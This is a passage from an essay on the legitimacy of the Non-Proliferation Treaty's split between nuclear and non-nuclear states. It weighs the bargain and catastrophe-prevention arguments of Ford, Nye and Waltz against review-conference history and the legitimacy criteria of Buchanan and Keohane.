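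When the parties met again in 2005, the United States and other nuclear-weapon states refused to acknowledge any obligation to pursue the thirteen steps, and the conference ended without a substantive agreement. Tannenwald takes the refusal as a sign that these states no longer considered disarmament an obligation. A less damaging interpretation is that they may have still accepted Article VI but regarded the steps as political promises that later governments could drop, since conference documents do not amend the treaty. But that defence weakens the basis for the 1995 extension, which rested on promises of the same kind.

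The atmosphere improved under President Obama, who said in Prague in 2009 that the United States had a "moral responsibility to act". In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan. Irish diplomats brokered a deal between the nuclear-weapon states and the Arab League to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, seventeen years after the original resolution. A Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, tried to arrange it but failed. American officials blamed Arab governments for refusing to talk directly to Israel, and the Arab League blamed the United States for failing to bring Israel to the table. Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in April 2013. Its ambassador said Egypt could not keep agreeing to outcomes that nobody implemented while others still expected it to honour the concessions it had made for them.

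Obama also signed an $85 billion programme to modernise the American arsenal, which Craig and Ruzicka say eased ratification of an arms-reduction treaty with Russia. They regard this as hypocrisy. A supporter of gradual disarmament could call it a concession needed to get the treaty through the Senate, but new weapons that will be in service for decades are hard to reconcile with a transition to disarmament.

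### Three failed conferences

The next three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed document, for different reasons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. That dispute concerned one of the promises that had secured the extension. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its forces occupied.

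The 2026 conference met in New York two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran. The immediate obstacle was a statement in paragraph 15 of the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and on 22 May decided not to put the text forward. In the closing statements, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately. Russia and China opposed this, so a plan for face-to-face discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own conduct was not adopted either.

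A failed conference is weak evidence about whether the nuclear powers are disarming. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the parties reached consensus in 1985, even though arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. Washington and Moscow had chosen to cooperate at that conference. In 2026 the dispute over Iran would probably have prevented agreement even if the nuclear powers had been disarming.

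The changes to the draft are more revealing. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that negotiators removed or weakened before the final version, including criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals, a reference to no first use, and the bargain view itself, stated as the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons.

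Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, adds that they forced out any passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft contained a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Non-nuclear states won one argument, keeping support for the test ban in the text despite strong American opposition.

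Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. On the narrow reading, this is harder to show for each state separately. The United States said that it had proposed talks among all five. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Russia had offered to keep to expired limits for another year. A government whose sincere offer is refused has arguably done its duty. But the deletions are hard to defend even on that reading, because Article VI must mean at least a commitment to begin negotiations.

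### Warheads and limits

The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its latest yearbook, puts the total in January 2026 at 12,187, more than 80 per cent below the peak. Craig and Ruzicka therefore went too far in claiming in 2013 that none of the five had moved "even nominally" towards disarmament, unless disarmament means only a plan to reach zero.

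Recent figures support the critics. The total number of warheads fell by only 54 during 2025, while the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose from 3,912 to 4,012, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others were retired and awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI expects the total to start growing in the coming years because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025.

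New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Nothing has replaced it, and Kimball writes that the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

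On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it contained no timetable. That morning President Trump had told Fox News that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He said a country needs only "about ten", but that such a cut would be hard for him to make. Xi Jinping called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons and did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This leaves a little room for negotiation, but a dialogue on risk could also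 let the three states keep their weapons indefinitely.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

Non-nuclear states lost patience with this process and adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It entered into force in January 2021 and forbids every party to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal or by agreeing to destroy it under a plan with deadlines, whereas Article VI sets none.

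By the end of the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in December 2026, 75 countries had joined and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. A treaty binds only its parties, so the ban has so far added duties for countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Speakers at the conference said that the ban complements the NPT, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports. The ban's members believe that the NPT's promise of disarmament has been broken. They have responded by renouncing nuclear weapons again, hoping that growing stigma will put pressure on countries that have not joined.

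### Whether consent was voluntary

The bargain argument depends on real consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one state obtained another's consent by the threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. The consent of the NPT's parties is valid by this legal standard.

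A moral standard of consent could be stricter. Craig and Ruzicka write that in 1995 Canada publicly led the campaign for a permanent treaty while the great powers were "twisting arms behind the scenes". They do not say which governments were pressured, or how. A small country that depended on American aid or trade might have found it hard to object. Because Article X required only a majority, a government that opposed permanence would have lost anyway, and could then only have left the treaty. It had accepted that procedure when it joined, but agreeing to a voting rule is a weaker form of consent than agreeing to the result.

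A government under pressure to consent may also have other reasons to do so, such as wanting a treaty that keeps its neighbours from arming. Craig and Ruzicka themselves think advanced industrial states cooperate for as long as they feel secure. If so, consent is fairly convincing for Canada or Ireland, but less so for a state that fears attack and has no nuclear-armed ally.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Staying in the treaty could count as continued agreement, but only if a state can bear the consequences of leaving. A country that withdrew could lose nuclear trade and face sanctions, or even an attack by governments that suspected it of building a bomb. Even if staying does count as agreement, a state that accepted five nuclear arsenals during a transition has not agreed to them permanently.

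### If the promise is broken

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of Article VI by any of the five nuclear-weapon states would not automatically end anyone's duties. On the simplest version of the bargain view, by contrast, the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons would lapse, just as one side of an ordinary contract can often stop performing when the other fails to perform. The Convention lets the other parties suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree. A single state may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A state that relied on slow disarmament would find such a change difficult to show, because the world's arsenals were larger when most of the treaty's members joined.

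In practice, a country also cannot suspend its promise towards the United States alone, since a bomb built in answer to American conduct would also threaten neighbours that may have kept all their promises. Non-nuclear states exchange promises with one another as well as with nuclear states, although the usual account of the bargain describes only the exchange with nuclear states. Argentina and Brazil both abandoned nuclear projects, and each benefits from the other's restraint whatever the United States or Russia does.

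An injured state may instead withdraw under Article X, but the "extraordinary events" it cites must relate to the treaty's subject. Fifty years of slow disarmament is hard to call an event, but an attack on inspected facilities might be one. In October 2026 Iran's parliament was preparing to consider leaving, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke*, while a government spokesman said that Iran would meet its obligations as long as it remained a party. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that, according to the chairman of the parliament's security commission, withdrawal bills were ready but the decision belonged to the state's leadership. Withdrawal is a poor remedy for a country that wants disarmament, because it frees that country from its own promise without making the nuclear powers keep theirs.

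The remaining possibility is that non-nuclear states still have a duty to abstain from nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the 2026 conference that every legal obligation under the treaty remained. She also warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not disarm. The two statements are compatible if one is about the law and the other is about what governments will do. But if non-nuclear states must abstain whether or not the five nuclear powers disarm, they are no longer abstaining in exchange for disarmament, and the inequality needs another justification.

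Many governments have settled between these options by keeping their existing promises and refusing to make new ones. Tannenwald reports that non-nuclear states that support the treaty have resisted stronger inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal and international control of fuel production. This resistance releases no one from the promise not to build a bomb, and it gives these states some bargaining power, but only on matters where the nuclear powers still need their agreement.

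## The case that preventing catastrophe justifies inequality

Some defenders of the NPT try to justify its inequality without relying on any promise from the five nuclear-weapon states. They argue that nuclear weapons could kill millions or even billions of people, and that each additional country that has them makes their use more likely. They conclude that a rule that stops the weapons spreading is worth keeping even if it stays unfair for ever. On this view, non-nuclear states should forgo nuclear weapons for the sake of everyone's safety, including their own, whatever the nuclear powers do about disarmament.

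### Ford's argument

Christopher Ford, the former American diplomat who defended the narrow reading of Article VI, put this case bluntly in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011). Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, and Norse settlers in North America refused to let the local people have iron swords. Outsiders wanted these weapons, but as far as Ford knows they did not complain that the monopoly was unfair. He calls that complaint "a curiously modern phenomenon". But its novelty is no evidence against it, and the Byzantines did not ask the Persians to promise by treaty never to make Greek fire, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of states without nuclear weapons.

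Ford expects critics to reply that nuclear weapons are a special case because they are so powerful. He points out that many of the same critics also say the weapons have no real use, so their owners can safely give them up. A country loses little by not having useless weapons, and if the weapons are useful, their owners may have good reason to keep them. But a weapon can give one country an advantage over an unarmed rival and still leave both worse off once both have it. A critic can therefore consistently say that an Indian bomb put Pakistan at a disadvantage and that neither country should have one.

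No earlier weapon could destroy humanity, except possibly some biological ones. Ford's central argument is that if nuclear weapons can, it is "essentially irrelevant" whether countries possess them in fair proportions, and letting more countries have them is no solution. An unfair arrangement is good enough if it prevents a catastrophe. Abolition would also end the inequality, but Ford treats this as a bonus, since campaigners want to abolish the weapons mainly because they are dangerous. He concludes that non-proliferation remains morally defensible even if complete disarmament never happens.

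Ford leaves open whether anyone, including the five, should have nuclear weapons. He says only that fairness will not settle the question.

He moves too quickly, though, from the claim that fairness matters less than survival to the claim that it doesn't matter. If inspecting every state were as safe as inspecting only non-nuclear states, fairness would be a good reason to inspect every state. Unfairness may also be dangerous, because the resentment it causes divides the treaty's parties when they most need to act together against a violator, as an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013) argued.

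### Why more bombs would not be a remedy

Bass (2020), a critic of the existing arsenals, supports Ford's claim that spreading the weapons is no remedy. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, he examines what he calls the argument from consistency, which holds that if one country may have the bomb, so may the others. He replies that one person's fraud does not entitle everyone else to do the same, and that one murder does not abolish the rule against murder. Societies also restrict dangerous things for good reasons, such as by letting only licensed doctors prescribe morphine.

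Bass then imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962, after keeping the bomb from other countries for openly racist reasons. People in those countries would be outraged by the racism, but more relieved to be alive. He takes complaints about a racist and hypocritical world order seriously, and thinks the remedy is for powerful countries to adopt fairer and more humane policies.

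The comparison with doctors supports Ford's argument less than it first seems to. Anyone who completes the training can get a medical licence, and a dangerous doctor can lose one, but under the NPT no country can now qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and none can lose that status through recklessness.

### Nye's four conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration. He published an article called "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" in 1985 and returned to the subject twenty years later in a column for the Taipei Times. He asked whether countries could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if they reasoned impartially and considered the consequences.

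If nobody had the bomb, Nye wrote, it would be best for nobody to invent it. But suppose governments had debated the matter in 1939. They might have begun by saying that every country should have the bomb or none should. If they had known that Nazi Germany would get it, they might have approved of the United States getting it first. He thought countries could accept inequality today under certain conditions, and gave four as examples:

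- The possessors limit the weapons' purpose to self-defence.
- They take special steps to make use of the weapons less likely.
- They use the weapons to help preserve the independence of all states, and not to build empires.
- They reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

Nye demands more than Ford does, because he sets conditions on how the possessors behave and requires that countries without the weapons be able to accept the arrangement. In 2005 he thought the NPT came close to meeting his conditions, which is harder to believe now. Nye (2023) describes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* how Russia invaded Ukraine, seized territory and used nuclear threats to deter Western responses. These actions break the first and third conditions. The expiry of New START and the modernisation of arsenals also make it doubtful that the fourth is met. In his column, Nye does not say what non-nuclear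 states may do when a possessor fails the conditions.

He does explain why a government cannot decide for itself to accept the risks of having a bomb. Its neighbours bear those risks too and may refuse them, though the choice might be its own if only its own people were at risk. New arsenals can also lead other states to build their own, as China's led India and then Pakistan to do, and they give terrorists more places to steal from.

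### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that every country with nuclear weapons has a 0.2% chance each year of using one, deliberately or by accident, and that each country's risk is independent of the others'. The 0.2% figure is invented. Each country then has a 99.8% chance of not using a weapon that year. With *n* such countries, the chance that at least one uses a weapon that year is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

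| Countries with nuclear weapons | Chance of use in one year | Chance of use over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 95% |

The NPT permits five states to have nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Some reports in 1962 predicted that up to thirty states would have them by the late 1970s, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *Nuclear Weapons and World Order*.

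On these assumptions, the world is safer when fewer states have nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear state can accept this without admiring any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, because the yearly risk it faces would more than triple if thirty states had nuclear weapons.

Only the number of possessors enters the formula, so replacing France with Brazil would change nothing, and the calculation does not show that these particular five should keep their weapons. Four possessors would be safer than five, and a world with none would be safest if nobody rearmed. The calculation also does not show that possessors owe nothing to everyone else, since they could greatly reduce the danger before fully disarming. If all nine halved their own risk to 0.1%, the combined yearly risk would fall to 0.9%, slightly less than if four of them disarmed and the other five changed nothing.

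The result depends on several assumptions, including that every possessor is equally risky. Nye thinks new possessors would often be riskier, because regions differ in how often governments fall, how firmly civilians control the military and how securely it guards its weapons. If he is right, the table understates the danger of having thirty possessors.

The table also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of what happened in earlier years. Nye argues that events in one year can change the odds of nuclear war in the next, so the risk is unlike tossing a coin until it lands heads, a comparison often made by people who call nuclear war inevitable. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders the year before. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated that if the risk is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of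 the previous year's level, the total risk for all time is only about 5%. With five possessors and the same starting risk, the table gives 39% over fifty years because it assumes that nobody ever becomes more careful.

The risk of nuclear war can also grow faster than the number of nuclear-armed countries, because these countries usually fear particular rivals and each new one adds more possible pairs of rivals than the last. Five nuclear-armed countries form 10 pairs, nine form 36 and thirty form 435. Most pairs would have no quarrel, but each new nuclear-armed country could bring several new confrontations.

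The safety argument also assumes that the treaty itself keeps the number of nuclear-armed states down. Nye himself partly credits American promises to defend allies, which made a bomb less necessary for countries such as Japan. If most countries would forgo nuclear weapons anyway, the unequal rule prevents less danger than its defenders suppose.

### Waltz's case for slow spread

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that gradual spread would be better than either no spread or rapid spread. He thought rapid change might be destabilising, but slow spread would give governments time to learn to live with the weapons.

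Waltz's main reason is that nuclear weapons make the possible losses of war so large and obvious that even a careless leader can see them. Governments often fight conventional wars because they expect to win with few losses, as Britain and France did before the Crimean War. A country defending its own territory also usually cares more about the outcome than an attacker does, which makes its threat to retaliate easier to believe. And a country that can deter attack has less need to conquer its neighbours for security. Waltz expected new nuclear states to behave as cautiously as the old ones, and noted that earlier fears about a nuclear China had proved unfounded.

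He also doubted that American pressure explained why so few countries had the bomb. By an estimate he took from Nye, more than forty could build one by then, but most felt fairly safe with their neighbours or had found protection elsewhere.

If Waltz is right, the example is wrong to assume that each country's yearly risk stays at 0.2% however many countries have nuclear weapons. For thirty nuclear-armed countries to be no more dangerous than nine, the average yearly risk per country would have to fall to about 0.06%. The example also ignores conventional wars. Waltz thought that some countries without nuclear weapons faced ruinous arms races and a high risk of conventional war, so a policy that prevents a few nuclear deaths might cause many deaths in conventional wars.

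In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), Waltz went further and denied that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon, which challenges the premise of Ford's argument. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, Waltz thought that a few well-chosen warheads would probably bring "rapid deescalation". No two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so this prediction is untested.

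The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 supports Waltz only weakly. Countries have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each country had run a 0.2% risk of a nuclear attack each year, there would still have been a 37% chance of no attack. Waltz would predict the record we have, but that record would not be surprising even if he were wrong.

Other evidence counts against Waltz. Bass notes that non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982. India and Pakistan fought a war at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after they tested nuclear devices. The economist Amartya Sen and the political scientist Scott Sagan have argued that Pakistan's new weapons emboldened its army. Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make governments exceedingly cautious, and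 starting a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour does not fit that expectation well, though a supporter of his could reply that the war stayed small.

In their joint book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan and Waltz disagree mainly about whether the weapons make countries safer. Sagan expects accidents, miscalculations and the habits of military organisations to cause a disaster that no leader intended. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the contest unfair because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz must be right every time. Bass adds that small arsenals give an enemy a reason to strike early, because it may hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. Nye calls the period before a country has a reliable deterrent a "valley of vulnerability". Even if thirty well-protected arsenals would be stable, the world would have to get through many such periods first.

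Three of Waltz's six reasons for optimism also concerned the balance between two superpowers, one of which collapsed in 1991. The rest do not depend on the Cold War, so he could still be right, but his view is a risky basis for policy. Bass cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan's rule that governments should adopt the policy most likely to avoid the worst disaster, unless it raises the chance of a lesser one by significantly more than it cuts the chance of the worst. In the example, holding the number of nuclear-armed states at nine instead of thirty cuts the yearly risk of nuclear use by about four percentage points. If any nuclear use counts as the worst disaster, allowing more states to get nuclear weapons would be the better policy only if it cut the yearly chance of a major conventional war by well over four points, and nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

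### Defenders who judge their own case

Ford and Nye both worked for the American government, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Nye wrote in his 1981 article *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* that he had been responsible for much of the policy it discussed, and called this a "possible barrier to objectivity". He later recalled wondering, while in office, whether his work was morally justified. He wrote his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) largely to answer that question for himself.

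Non-nuclear states have reasons to distrust such judges. A reply to Ford in Foreign Policy In Focus cites John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, as saying that "higher civilizations" had always kept their place against lower ones by devising better weapons. The article adds that small states are most offended by the assumption that only "rational actors" can be trusted with the bomb. Ford's essay does not depend on that assumption, because he opposes the spread of nuclear weapons no matter who gets them. The complaint applies more to Nye, because he argues that authoritarian states would be the most likely to cheat on disarmament.

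Nuclear-armed states can be right that new arsenals are dangerous even though they have an interest in preventing them. Most governments without nuclear weapons agree about the danger, and the 122 that adopted the prohibition treaty had no arsenals to protect. But they reject the argument that this danger justifies tolerating existing arsenals. Self-interest could easily lead an American or Russian official to see the risk from a foreign bomb as intolerable and the risk from his own country's as a regrettable necessity. Nye (2022) wrote that all countries would benefit more in the long term from strong non-proliferation rules than from having their own arsenals, which, if true, applies to the United States too.

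### The same argument against existing arsenals

Nye's point about third parties applies to every state with nuclear weapons. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill people in countries that had no part in it, and those countries have as much right to refuse that risk as Iran's neighbours do.

Bass draws this conclusion openly. He thinks self-defence can justify acquiring strategic nuclear weapons, the kind that destroy cities, only in an extreme emergency. The country must face an enemy whose victory would threaten liberal civilisation, and must have exhausted its other military and diplomatic options. Its government must answer to its people, must not use the weapons for blackmail or prestige or help others acquire them, and must work to get rid of them once the emergency ends.

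Bass thinks that probably none of today's strategic arsenals meets this standard. Israel's comes closest, because of Arab and Iranian threats to destroy the country, but he thinks Israel has not done enough to seek peace. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are gone, and he does not regard Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin as a danger on the scale of Napoleon, let alone Hitler. A reader who thinks Russia or China is more dangerous could apply the same test and reach a different verdict on the American arsenal, but that verdict would still have to be based on present dangers.

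Nuclear weapons have spread slowly over forty years. Eight countries had a nuclear device when Nye wrote *Nuclear Ethics*, and nine had one by 2023, since Pakistan and North Korea had joined the list and South Africa had left it. So far, this is evidence against the claim by some critics that inequality cannot last. One of them, the American writer Jonathan Schell, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, thought it impossible to keep nuclear weapons while stopping other countries from getting them. Schell may yet prove right, but the case against existing arsenals cannot rest on a prediction that the system is about to collapse.

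### What possessors would have to show

If nuclear weapons are as dangerous as Ford says, a state that has them needs to show that giving them up would be more dangerous than keeping them. Nye argues that it would be. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so a government that cheated on a disarmament agreement could threaten everyone who had kept it. North Korea and Libya both ran secret programmes while they belonged to the NPT. Nye also fears that unilateral disarmament would embolden aggressors, and says that Article VI cannot require prompt disarmament unless that would make the world more stable.

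South Africa scrapped its own nuclear weapons by 1991 and joined the NPT, and it was not invaded. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances that its borders would be respected, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Nye doubts that keeping the weapons would have protected Ukraine, because its engineers would have needed time to make them usable and Russia might have intervened sooner. Even so, few governments would conclude from Ukraine's experience that disarming is safe.

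Each possessor would need its own case. In the invented example, the yearly risk with five possessors is 1.0%, and Britain's disarmament would cut it to 0.8%. To justify keeping its weapons on safety grounds, Britain would have to argue that disarming would add more than 0.2 percentage points of risk elsewhere, perhaps by tempting an aggressor or leading another European country to build a bomb. The United States can make such an argument more easily, since Japan and South Korea might build their own weapons if it stopped protecting them. Nye notes, however, that the American troops stationed in Japan make the promise to protect it believable, rather than nuclear weapons on Japanese soil.

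The fear of cheating also justifies far fewer weapons than the largest arsenals contain. A country worried that a rival might hide a few dozen bombs needs enough of its own to retaliate. In 1981, the United States had nearly ten thousand warheads. Waltz, who thought the danger of nuclear weapons was exaggerated, cited an estimate that year that one thousand, carried by about six submarines, could destroy about three quarters of the Soviet Union's industrial targets.

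## What theories of legitimacy require of unequal rules

Defenders who call the NPT a bargain rely on the consent of non-nuclear states, while those who point to the risk of catastrophe rely on the treaty's benefits. Philosophers disagree about whether consent, benefit or something else gives an international institution the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane do not discuss the NPT, but their standard for legitimacy draws on both consent and benefit and is detailed enough to apply to the treaty.

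### Consent

On the simplest view, an institution is legitimate if states consented to create it through the recognised procedures of international law. The NPT would then have authority over its 191 parties but not over India, which has not joined. Buchanan and Keohane reject this view because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot confer it on an institution. For example, Iran signed the NPT in 1968 under the Shah, and Iranians had no free vote on it.

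Buchanan and Keohane also deny that every state must consent for an institution to be legitimate, even if the requirement is meant to protect weak states from strong ones. It would let any tyranny deprive a valuable institution of legitimacy. Weak states are also a majority in most institutions, and they usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside the rules than from powerful states dominating within them.

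The consent of democracies matters more, but Buchanan and Keohane think it is not enough to make an institution legitimate. A weak democracy may join only because staying out would harm it too much. Officials also make many decisions that voters never approved, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane adopt a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. They do not require global democracy, because there is no worldwide political community that could practise it.

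A few democracies can stay out without defeating the presumption, as Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002. India is a harder case because it wants to take part in governing nuclear technology but objects to the terms, and more than a sixth of the world's people live there. Dozens of other democracies have remained in the NPT, so the treaty probably passes the test. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could show continuing consent by periodically reaffirming a treaty. The NPT's parties had one such occasion, in 1995, when they made the treaty permanent.

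In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson agrees that international law does not get its legitimacy from state consent, but argues that consent matters for democratic reasons. In a separate article on democratic state consent, Besson requires that consent be free, fair and informed. The reported pressure on states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 is therefore relevant, even though the extension was lawful.

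### Three criteria applied to the treaty

Buchanan and Keohane's first criterion is minimal moral acceptability. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, which mainly means violating the least disputed human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. Forbidding a government to build nuclear weapons violates none of these rights, but enforcing the ban might. In the 1990s the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, partly to make it give up its suspected weapons of mass destruction. The UN then had to set up a programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food, to prevent malnutrition. Sanctions that starved people would fail this criterion even if they stopped a government from building nuclear weapons.

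The criterion does not settle whether the existing arsenals are acceptable. Nuclear deterrence threatens the inhabitants of cities, but philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a threat that nobody carries out violates their right to physical security. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources to perform it. Critics of the NPT can answer that the parties wrote a disarmament duty into Article VI themselves. But that duty falls on governments, and the IAEA has no power to disarm anyone.

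The second criterion, comparative benefit, requires an institution to provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more and switching would not impose an excessive burden. The NPT passes when compared with having no treaty, unless Waltz is right that the slow spread of nuclear weapons is safer. The prohibition treaty would do more to reduce nuclear danger if every nuclear-armed state joined and complied, but none is willing to join, so it is not currently a feasible alternative.

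This is a problem because the privileged states are the ones making the alternative infeasible. If their refusal counts as a fixed fact, they can make their privilege legitimate by declining to give it up. Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial safeguard. They argue that when the people who run an institution could make it much more effective but persistently do not, that suggests they are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. A procedure for questioning the five nuclear-weapon states about their own disarmament reports would take little effort, yet the 2026 review conference ended without one.

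The third criterion is integrity, which an institution lacks if its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures or major goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India looks similar, although the group is separate from the NPT. The NPT does worst on this criterion. Its parties' record on disarmament is mixed, because arsenals have shrunk but the nuclear-weapon states have abandoned promises they made at review conferences.

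An institution can fail one of the three criteria and still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane treat the criteria as considerations that add up, so an institution's claim to legitimacy becomes stronger as it meets more of them, and meets them more fully. They allow that an institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it protects basic human rights in important ways and the alternatives are worse. The NPT fits that description if it makes nuclear war less likely. Its legitimacy by this standard therefore depends heavily on the safety argument, and someone persuaded by Waltz would have much less reason to accept the treaty as legitimate.

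### Room for outsiders to object

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the three criteria, and people disagree about what its goals should be. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require an institution to explain its important policies publicly, release the information critics need, and be able to revise its goals and its rules about who answers to whom. Independent groups must be able to check and interpret what it releases.

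Accountability alone does not make an institution legitimate, because the institution may answer to the wrong people. "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" gives the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donors. Under the NPT, non-nuclear states answer to IAEA inspectors, and the agency's board can refer a violation to the Security Council. The five nuclear-weapon states answer to a review conference that adopts its conclusions by consensus, so the conference can formally criticise them only with their agreement.

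Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives buyers good reason to suspect the worst. In their view, persistent refusal to share information is enough to create a presumption that an institution is illegitimate. They accept that secrecy can sometimes be justified, for example because negotiators take more extreme positions when the public is watching. A nuclear-armed state can reasonably hide the location of its submarines. It has less excuse for hiding how many warheads it has, a figure the United States has published in some years. Where governments don't publish figures, researchers at bodies such as SIPRI estimate them, which is the kind of outside checking Buchanan and Keohane want.

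Governments and campaigners have used the NPT's review conferences for decades to criticize its division of states into nuclear and non-nuclear. But each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment, so the critics have almost no prospect of changing that rule.

### The complaint about domination

Buchanan and Keohane concede that a minimal human-rights standard does not answer the common complaint that rich countries dominate international institutions and take an unjustifiably large share of the benefits. They do not add a fairness test, because people disagree about whether fairness requires equality, what should be equal, and how unfair an institution can be before it loses legitimacy. Instead, they require institutions to support informed argument about these questions and to revise their terms in light of it.

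In a conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) objects that this turns political conflicts into problems of missing information. He also thinks Buchanan and Keohane treat inequalities of power as anomalies, even though powerful states set the terms of institutions from the start.

The objection applies strongly to the NPT. Every government already knows which states have the bomb and what Article VI says. In 2026 the nuclear-weapon states removed disarmament commitments from the review conference's draft because they did not want to be bound by them, and better information would not have changed that. Buchanan and Keohane can reply that they require revisable terms as well as information. But the favoured states must approve any revision of the NPT, so the treaty fails that requirement for the same reason critics call it a form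 of domination.

In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz proposes that the standard for legitimacy should rise with an institution's power over the people subject to its rules. The Security Council would have to meet stricter requirements of participation and accountability than the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates matters such as radio frequencies. Scherz also distinguishes those a rule binds, who need reasons to comply, from those it merely affects, who need reasons not to interfere.

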